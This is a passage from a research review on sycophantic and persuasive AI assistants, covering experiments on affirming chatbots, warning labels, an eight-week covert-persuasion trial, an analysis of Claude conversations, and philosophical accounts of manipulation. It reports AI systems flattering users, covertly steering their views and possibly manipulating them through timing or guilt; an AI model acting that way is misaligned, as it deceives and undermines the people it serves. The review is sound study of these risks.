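The assistant's verdict changed how people judged their past behaviour more than it changed their plans. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one the assistant had affirmed would feel more in the right about 67% of the time, but would be less willing to repair the relationship only about 57% of the time.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves as the person in a story about a conflict and read a single reply. Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong in each story. In one, the person announces a pregnancy to relatives at the home of a sister-in-law who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. The affirming reply said the person had handled it "as cautiously as possible", while the disapproving one called their actions "poorly thought out".

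The effects were larger than in the live conversations. The affirming reply raised participants' ratings of how right they were by 2.07 and 1.55 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34 and 1.04 points. People may rely more on a verdict about an imagined conflict because they have no memories of it to weigh against the verdict.

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the story. Half apologised or admitted fault after the affirming reply, compared with 75% after the disapproving one. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody received the messages. Participants were also asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which may have prompted them to repeat the verdict they had just read.

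One of these experiments varied whether people thought an AI or a human had written the reply. Those who thought it was an AI trusted the reply less and rated it lower, but it influenced their judgement about as much. The experiment could have missed a difference in influence of half a point, but the content of the verdict clearly mattered more than its supposed source.

The verdict also had more influence on people who considered its source objective. They may have treated it as information about how an impartial outsider would see the conflict, which would fit an incentive account. But people who already agreed with a verdict may also have been more likely to call its source objective.

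### Comparisons with a neutral assistant or none

Both of the assistants that Cheng and colleagues compared took a side. The difference between them therefore has two parts:

affirming − disapproving = (affirming − no verdict) + (no verdict − disapproving)

The published percentages imply that people rated themselves about 4.2 out of 7 for being in the right after the disapproving assistant, and about 5.2 after the affirming one. The experiment can't show whether criticism made people doubt themselves, affirmation raised their ratings, or both, because it had no neutral comparison. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

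The live conversations also can't show that affirmation worsened people's judgement. The team deliberately chose conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side, so some affirmed participants may have been right.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an affirming assistant with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, participants did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, after one conversation with the affirming assistant than after one with the neutral assistant.

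This suggests that disapproval may explain much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions. If people take neutral replies as approval, the neutral assistant may have had some of the same effect as the affirming one.

The affirming assistant did affect how people felt about talking to others. In another experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two assistants and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the affirming assistant expected that making that person understand them would take more effort than the other group did (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

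In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared talking to an assistant with not talking to one. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how much money to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In some rounds they then decided immediately, and in others they talked to an assistant for about three minutes before deciding.

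The ordinary assistant behaved much like commercial ones. It flattered people, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported their initial leaning. Instructing a second version to help people feel confident about their leaning increased this share to 77%.

If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, it should increase polarisation, which Conlon and Schwardmann define for each decision as:

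average choice of people leaning towards more − average choice of people leaning towards less

Without a conversation, this gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary assistant reduced it by 0.22, and the more sycophantic version reduced it by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. The extra sycophancy therefore removed the conversation's moderating effect, but it did not push people further than they would have gone alone.

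This result contradicted the predictions of 82% of 249 researchers, who had expected a sycophantic assistant to increase polarisation in these decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a flattering assistant mentions useful points that people had overlooked. In support of this, people's errors on questions with a correct answer were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary assistant.

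Participants discussed a decision about $3 with the assistant before acting, so they had no past behaviour to defend, and the assistant wasn't judging them. The effect was similar for moral and non-moral decisions, but none of the decisions threatened participants' view of themselves as much as a real conflict, such as a quarrel with a friend, can.

An assistant that only confirms what people think may also affect them differently from one that adds some counterarguments. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people try to discover a rule. Conlon and Schwardmann cite it as evidence that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information in favour of existing beliefs.

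### Warning labels

If affirmation influences people because they mistake it for impartial advice, a warning should weaken that influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Over eight rounds, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with the same affirming assistant, which had the instructions that Cheng and colleagues had used.

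A quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. One version said only that the chatbot was an AI. Another added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest version also warned that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows the effect of each label compared with no label, as an effect size (d).

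| Rating | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the assistant's morals | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its ability | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Having been in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

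Both warnings made people slightly more sceptical of the assistant, but neither clearly changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The team concludes that warnings change how people see the assistant without reducing its influence on them.

This conclusion overstates the contrast. The warnings lowered ratings of the assistant's objectivity by 0.11 and people's sense of being in the right by a similar amount, 0.08 or 0.09, although only the first estimate is statistically significant.

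The team decided in advance that a benefit smaller than 0.15 would not matter. The confidence intervals for the two warnings include reductions of 0.19 and 0.20 in the sense of being in the right, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. The evidence that warnings fail is better for willingness to repair the relationship, where the interval for the strongest warning rules out an increase larger than 0.09.

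Even a reduction of 0.20 would be only about a third of the 0.63 difference between the affirming and disapproving assistants. A warning is therefore unlikely to have as large an effect as changing what the assistant says.

The labels did not detectably change how much people felt understood, validated and cared for. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that affirmation may work through these feelings, which a warning about accuracy does not address. Ratings of a chatbot were also a poor guide to its influence in the investment experiment by Rahman, Cowan and Desai.

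### Verdicts on moral questions

People also ask assistants whether an action is right in general. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It argued for the sacrifice in some replies and against it in others, although the questions differed only in wording.

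The team showed one of these replies to each participant, who then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge. Some participants knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others thought it came from a "moral advisor".

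People were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if the advice supported it, whether or not they knew the advice came from ChatGPT. In the bridge version, the advice changed which answer the majority gave. Knowing the source may have weakened the advice's influence in this version, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.054).

The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the team excluded everyone who couldn't later say what the advice was and who had given it. The team had planned this exclusion in advance, but people who ignore advice are probably more likely to forget it, so the results may overstate how much advice influences everyone who reads it.

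80% of participants said they would have given the same answer without the advice. But what they said they would have thought without it depended on which advice they had received. The team had assigned the advice at random, so some participants must have been wrong about its influence.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did. It did not influence every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more influenced by both sources, and this was unrelated to their trust in AI.

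Later work by Krügel and colleagues, who ran the trolley research, examined whether people need reasons to accept advice. This work includes *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). They found that people accepted advice as readily without reasons as with them, even when it supposedly came from a moral advisor. They suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma.

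In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery or agreement did. People deciding how to invest can learn something from an argument, whereas someone facing the trolley problem already knows all the facts and may just want somebody else to decide.

These studies concern moral judgements about a hypothetical act, so they can't show how people respond when an assistant condemns something they have done. The results from Cheng and colleagues are more relevant, but don't show how much of the effect was due to condemnation.

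### Whether criticism provokes resistance

Criticism can backfire if people feel it threatens their freedom to choose, a response psychologists call reactance. In *Polite But Boring*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine telling a chatbot that they were about to ignore good advice. In one scenario, a person with high blood pressure plans to eat a large fast-food meal.

The chatbot corrected participants bluntly ("You should not eat…"), politely ("Have you considered…") or with a slip of the tongue that seemed to reveal what it really thought. On a 7-point scale, anger averaged 2.45 after the blunt correction and 1.73 after the polite one (d = 0.70). Participants also found the blunt correction more threatening to their freedom (2.75 against 2.00) and less persuasive (2.62 against 3.44). The slips made participants about as angry as the blunt correction did, and surprised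 them more than the polite one did.

Even the blunt chatbot did not make most people angry, since 2.45 is well below the middle of the scale. Tone may not be the only cause of the difference, because the polite examples often gave a reason, such as better health, while the blunt ones just told people what to do. Nobody ate or gave up a meal, and the study measured persuasion by the participants' own opinion of the message.

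People may dislike criticism and still act on it. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Rea and colleagues in which an impolite robot coach made people exercise harder than a polite one did. Researchers who measured only anger would conclude that the impolite robot had failed.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examined whether repeated disagreement makes people less willing to take advice. Participants who considered themselves experts became less receptive to an AI that always gave advice. The decline was larger among those who had experienced less disagreement, the opposite of what would be expected if the disagreement had annoyed them. However, the researchers did not randomly vary how often the AI disagreed within this group, and disagreeing with an answer is milder than criticising a person.

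### Whether criticism drives users away

People give lower ratings to assistants that offer less approval, but they don't necessarily stop talking to them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. They also trusted the objective assistant less than an ordinary one. But they exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others (3.57 per discussion, compared with 3.28 to 3.41). This is weak evidence about use at home, because study participants may continue a conversation they would otherwise abandon.

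Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled assistants, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the affirming assistant, and they were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to mention objective advice.

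However, people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and seemed slightly less willing to use it again. The ordinary assistant was already flattering, so people may like some approval without wanting more. They may also want more approval when they discuss a personal problem than when they decide how much to invest.

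*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users wrote posts valuing validation as emotional support, while others complained that praise became meaningless when ChatGPT would validate any position. These posts show why some users want criticism, but not how many do, because people with strong opinions are more likely to post.

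### What users might hide from an assistant

People who expect an assistant to judge them might leave out details that make them look bad, or pretend to ask on behalf of a friend. The experiments on affirming assistants do not show how often this happens. Cheng and colleagues let people tell their own side of a conflict, but did not test whether expecting disapproval changed what participants disclosed.

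*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Komura and Nomura, 2026) compared two chatbot styles and found differences in some features of the language people used to talk about themselves. This doesn't show that people were hiding anything or feared disapproval.

The evidence from interviews is mixed. People worried less about the impression they made when they thought a computer controlled a virtual human, but students in the study by Guven and colleagues skipped questions only when the interviewer was an AI. Neither situation is much like asking an assistant for help with something shameful or illegal.

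A user who expects the assistant to disapprove may behave differently from one who expects it to report them. Researchers could separate the effects of these two expectations by randomly assigning participants to be told that the assistant will give no moral opinion, that it will give one privately, or that it may pass the conversation to a human reviewer. If participants then described an event with reliable records, researchers could check their accounts against the records to see what each group left out.

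### From one conversation to a change in values

A change in values is a lasting shift in what a person considers good, right or important. Someone who decides they were right to leave their brother off a guest list has changed their mind about one event. They may care as much about family and fairness as before, but think these values did not require them to invite him.

Cheng and colleagues measured opinions and intentions immediately after the conversation but did not check who later apologised. The question about changing certain aspects of oneself comes closest to measuring values, but the published result combines it with the questions about apologising and making things better.

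Participants said they would have given the same answer without ChatGPT, and Krügel and colleagues conclude from this that they adopted its moral stance as their own. Participants may also have said this to seem consistent with the answer they had just given. The experiment took about five minutes and covered one dilemma, so it can't show whether participants would judge other cases differently.

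The effect of many conversations also can't be estimated by multiplying the effect of one. If each conversation with an affirming rather than a disapproving assistant permanently lowered willingness to repair relationships by 0.49 points, ten conversations would lower it by 4.9 points on a scale that spans six. The effect must therefore fade or level off, unless later conversations have less influence.

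A three-week trial can show whether effects last or build up, but it would still need to measure more than the topics people discussed with the assistant. Researchers could test for a change in values by asking participants to judge unfamiliar conflicts weeks later, without an assistant, and comparing their judgements with those of people who had talked to a neutral assistant or to none. If affirmation had changed the participants' values, they should excuse similar behaviour in a stranger as well as in themselves.

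## Longer trials and conversation records on whether users' values change

Three tests help distinguish a change in values from a change of mind about one event. A change in values should last after the conversations stop, extend to cases the assistant never discussed, and affect what the person does. Suppose an assistant keeps praising someone for putting themselves first. If this changed their values, months later they would also excuse a colleague for doing the same, and might visit an ill relative less often.

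The second test is based on the definition of values as guiding principles that hold across situations, which *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) takes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people to test the common fear that a chatbot could slowly steer its users through remarks they barely notice. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

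Covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the three groups were equally large, the margin of error for the covert effect is roughly 0.09 standard deviations, so the true effect could be zero but is unlikely to be much above 0.12.

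The open conversation probably had a larger effect because everyone who had it discussed the policy. The covert chatbot argued for the policy only when the topic came up, and its average effect includes people who never raised it. If only one participant in ten did, an average effect of 0.034 would mean an effect of 0.34 among those people, almost as large as that of the open conversation. The trial is good evidence that covert argument on one policy changes little across a whole population of users, but weaker evidence that people resist it when they encounter it.

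Telling people that an AI aims to persuade them doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI, and telling them that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments did weaken it. An assistant that argues openly can set out its whole case, instead of hiding its aim and slipping in arguments only where they fit.

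Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when told to argue for a side, but that the models' ordinary political slant had no detectable effect.

These results are less reassuring about an assistant that judges its users. Economic policy may rarely come up, but someone who often asks for advice about their family gives the assistant a chance to judge them each time. An assistant that tended to excuse selfishness, for example, could do so in hundreds of conversations, and nobody has run an eight-week trial of such an assistant.

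### How much persuasion remains months later

Most of the 21-point effect may also be temporary, since the open conversation came at the end of the trial. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how quickly such effects fade. AI systems and human persuaders, including champion debaters, tried to persuade people about British policies in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of those people rated the policies again.

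The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

If the effect of open conversation in the eight-week trial faded as much as the AI's effect did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would shrink from 0.36 standard deviations to about 0.05. That is close to the estimate for covert argument, although the covert effect might fade too.

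Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour in a separate experiment, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to a persuasive AI gave about 21 pence more, on average, than those who had chatted about something unrelated. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, so it had apparently not made people more generous.

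A large effect on people's attitudes doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, but that the AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated.

AI may also be better at weakening people's views than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to do one or the other. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but showed no sign that the AI could strengthen those views. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that a flattering assistant did not push people further than they would have gone alone. An assistant that always agrees may do more to preserve people's existing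 values than to give them new ones.

### Moral ratings after two weeks

The experiment that comes closest to measuring values concerned moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

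The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The table shows the average ratings of the 47 people who returned after two weeks. It excludes the acts on which the chatbot argued for strictness.

| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

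The persuasive chatbot's effect lasted two weeks, which is notable after such a short conversation, but it did not grow. Both times it was measured, the chatbot lowered ratings by 0.47 points more than the neutral conversations did. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger, but that leaves out the fall in ratings after the neutral conversations.

Some of the change in ratings may not be due to persuasion. When people rate something twice, extreme first ratings tend to be followed by more moderate ones, partly because chance made the first ones extreme. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so this drift would look like persuasion. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations started near the middle, so they would have drifted less. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled out this explanation with further analyses, but randomly choosing which way the chatbot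 argued would have been more convincing.

"Lasting changes in human moral values" is too strong a description of what the experiment found. Participants rated the same acts each time, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone who softened towards one manager became more tolerant of favouritism in general. Even their views on how severely to punish the same wrongdoers changed little and inconsistently, and the experiment didn't measure how participants behaved.

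### Writing with a slanted assistant

Covert influence can be much more effective when the person is already working on the topic. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. The suggestions shifted the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

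Most participants did not notice the slant in the assistant's suggestions, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing with the assistant "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". People who accept a suggested sentence present it as their own, and may then start to believe it or want their later answers to match it.

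*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) confirmed the effect in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. On topics including the death penalty, fracking and voting rights, people's attitudes moved towards the position built into the autocomplete suggestions. Someone's view of the death penalty is closer to their values than their view of social media is. But both teams measured attitudes on the same topic just after the writing task, so their experiments don't show whether the change lasted.

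Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent their attitudes from shifting. The warning labels on affirming chatbots also had little effect on how users judged their own quarrels.

Other kinds of warning may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief intervention helped people resist persuasion in conversation, and *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which just-in-time warnings reduced compliance. A warning may help more when people can see an argument coming and answer it than when the argument completes a sentence they are writing.

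### Moral verdicts in real conversations

In experiments, researchers decide what the chatbot argues for. To study ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions.

For value judgements, they used these levels:

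| Level | What the conversation looks like |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on values but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on the assistant to decide what is right, for example by asking whether they are a good person |
| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to the assistant |

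A small language model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* found severe cases involving value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 such cases daily. Mild cases of each of the three kinds occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

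The numbers are less exact than they look. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. Small error rates also matter when counting something rare. If the model wrongly marked 1 conversation in 5,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about 40% of the severe cases it reported.

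In the summaries of moderate and severe cases, the assistant most often judged somebody's character, for example by calling a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also told users what to do, such as leave, and whether their own actions were right. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three kinds of risk, the highest share of any subject, compared with under 1% for software development.

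Sharma and colleagues separately looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted following the assistant's advice. They found such signs for distorted beliefs (0.048% of conversations) and distorted actions (0.018%), but none for value judgements. The method could have missed changes in values, because it depends on users noticing the change, minding it and saying so in the same conversation, and people whose values have changed may not regret it.

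### How users rated the verdicts

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Training an assistant to maximise these ratings might therefore encourage it to give verdicts. However, a standard model that Anthropic trained to predict which replies people prefer neither strongly favoured nor discouraged such replies.

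Some conversations in the rated sample showed signs of distorted value judgements, and users gave these fewer thumbs up than average. The measure made this almost certain, because it counted regret as one of the signs. Users who adopted a false belief gave more thumbs up than average, perhaps because they still held it.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Complaints about ordinary mistakes may also have become rarer as newer models made fewer of them, which would make everything else a larger share of the sample.

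### What the records leave out

Conversation records can't show what users would have thought without the assistant. Suppose 100 people ask whether their partner treats them badly, the assistant says yes, and 40 leave within a year. The answer may have persuaded all 40, or they may have asked because they had already half decided to go. To tell which, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who asked a friend, a neutral assistant or nobody.

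Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user held the same view a month later, applied it to other people or acted on it. This means they couldn't apply any of the three tests for value change. Their categories measure how far users hand over moral judgement, which could happen without any change in values. For example, someone may ask an assistant for verdicts every day because it reliably agrees with what they already believe.

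In the conversation records, most of the moral verdicts users ask for are about people in their own lives, whereas the long persuasion experiments have been about public policy. A trial should therefore use moral questions about people the users know.

### Trials that would measure values

Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials and mention two of sustained AI use, by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) and Kirk and colleagues (2025). Both measured health and well-being, and neither found a clear long-term benefit. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to assistants that differ in how they judge users, followed the participants for weeks or months, and measured their values directly.

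Such a trial could compare an assistant that passes moral judgement when users describe their lives with one that only helps them think things through. Some weeks later, participants could judge unfamiliar conflicts, answer a general questionnaire about values, and make a real choice, such as whether to give up time or money for somebody else.

Such a trial would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting one as small as the 0.034 found for covert argument would take about 13,600 per group, although measuring everyone's values beforehand would reduce both numbers. Only a company with many users could easily run a trial of that size, and it would be testing its own product.

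## When an evaluation becomes manipulation

A trial could show that an assistant changes its users' values, but not that it manipulates them. A friend's honest criticism can change somebody's values too, and few people would call that manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from other kinds of influence.

A user tells a chat assistant that she plans to leave her job and work freelance. She has savings for four months and no clients yet. She also mentions that her colleagues did her work while she was ill last year. The assistant might give any of these replies:

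- A reasoned criticism: four months is a short time to find clients, so she should find one or two before she resigns.
- Unearned praise: her plan is brave and carefully thought out.
- A remark meant to make her feel guilty: her colleagues stood by her when she was ill, and now they will have to do her work again.
- A true warning at a chosen moment: a company in her field has laid off forty people. The assistant found this news a week ago but mentions it only when she says she has been lying awake worrying about the rent.

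### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

The warning fits this definition best because the user sees the news but doesn't know that the assistant held it back until she was anxious. The praise also fits if she takes it for an honest appraisal and can't easily find out that the assistant praises nearly every plan. The guilt remark doesn't fit if she can see what it is meant to do.

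*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. People should most want to do what they think they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to things only as much as they matter. Manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these standards.

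Whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own view of the standards. Noggle compares this to lying, where someone who says something false but believes it is mistaken rather than lying. Praise is therefore manipulative if the speaker doesn't believe it, but sincere enthusiasm for a bad plan is not.

True statements can also be manipulative on this account. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is afraid of losing her job. While she and her partner Jack discuss whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the possible layoffs so that she will be too anxious to resist him. The layoffs in the freelancer's field are more relevant to her decision than the possible layoffs at Jill's job were to the holiday plans. Warning the freelancer is manipulative only if the speaker is trying to make her give the layoffs more weight than they deserve.

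Whether the guilt remark is manipulative also depends on the speaker's intent. Noggle sees nothing manipulative in describing starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves. The remark is a kind of advice if the speaker thinks the user has given her colleagues too little thought, but manipulation if the speaker thinks the user owes them nothing more.

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, and "sufficiently" leaves room for judgement. For example, officials might warn that a habit triples the risk of death from heart disease, when the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true, but "triples" sounds far more alarming than "two more deaths in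 100,000". Sunstein counts this as mild manipulation, which the officials might be able to justify if it saved lives.

Sunstein's list of possible cases of manipulation begins with a father who tries to get his adult child to visit by saying that he raised the child for years and may not live much longer. According to the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he now describes manipulation as trickery that fails to respect reflective choice, and still gives an open guilt appeal as an example. The word "trickery" fits that example poorly, because the listener sees through the appeal.

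| Reply | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned criticism | Not manipulative | Not manipulative if sincere | Not manipulative |
| Unearned praise | Manipulative if she takes it for an honest appraisal | Manipulative if the speaker doesn't believe it | Manipulative to the extent that it replaces thinking about the plan |
| Guilt remark | Not manipulative if she sees what it is doing | Manipulative if the speaker thinks the guilt is undeserved | Manipulative to the extent that guilt crowds out reflection |
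| Timed warning | Manipulative, because the reason for the timing is hidden | Manipulative if the speaker wants the layoffs to weigh too much | Manipulative to the extent that it relies on fear |

Under all three accounts, the reasoned criticism is not manipulation, even if it is harsh or wrong. But the wording alone doesn't determine whether a response is manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. The same sensible advice about savings would meet this definition if the user's employer were secretly paying for an assistant that discourages staff from leaving.

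### Whether an assistant can intend to manipulate

Noggle's account depends on what the speaker believes and intends, which makes it hard to apply to software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) instead describes manipulation by AI along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't combine these into a definition, because each has its own problems.

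A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward it receives in training. To train an assistant on approval, developers typically collect people's ratings of its replies, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then adjust the assistant to produce replies with high predicted ratings. No one has to ask for flattery. If people rate praise more highly than accurate criticism, training rewards this sequence:

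praise → the user feels good → a higher rating → a higher reward

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people rated the affirming assistant's replies more highly than the disapproving one's. The incentive may be weaker in other systems, since Anthropic's preference model neither strongly favoured nor discouraged replies that risked distorting users' judgement. Approval ratings would probably discourage the guilt remark, because few people like feeling guilty.

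An incentive doesn't show intent, because a system may never learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that the system has a mind or that its designers are any less responsible.

Under one test based on criminal law, a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. The assistant could have criticised the plan instead of praising it, but the other conditions are much harder to check. High ratings increased its reward during training, but it may receive no reward when it talks to users, so it's unclear what would count as a benefit. Researchers also can't easily read the network to find out what, if anything,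 it foresees. The praise may just be a habit from training, or an imitation of flattering text on the internet.

Another test is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Researchers could tell the trained assistant, without retraining it, that a particular user gives praise low ratings. This would reveal more than training copies of the assistant with raters who dislike praise, because almost any trained system would adapt to such raters. If the assistant switched to criticism for that user, its praise would look more like a means of winning approval. But an assistant that simply respects users' preferences would switch too, so researchers would also need to include users who ask for honesty and then give honest replies low ratings.

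If intent can't be found in the software, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking instead at what the designers or the user intended, what the product is for, or which effects were foreseeable. Judging a system by its foreseeable effects resembles judging a person for negligence.

Some philosophers have also relaxed the requirement of intent for humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised 2026) describes Marcia Baron's view that manipulators may be merely reckless about how they get their way. In Michael Klenk's view, manipulators disregard whether their method gives the other person real reasons. A developer who trains an assistant on approval and never checks whether its praise is deserved comes close to this description, even without wanting to deceive anyone. Klenk's account is therefore easier to apply to an assistant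 than Noggle's, because it depends on what the developer checked rather than what the software intended.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI should meet stricter standards than people do, and defines manipulation without requiring intent. On this view, a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly with the relevant information and time to think. The praise is manipulative if the user would have waited after working out a proper budget. But the reasoned criticism could be manipulative too, if it contained an honest mistake about the job market and she gave up a plan she would otherwise have endorsed because of it.

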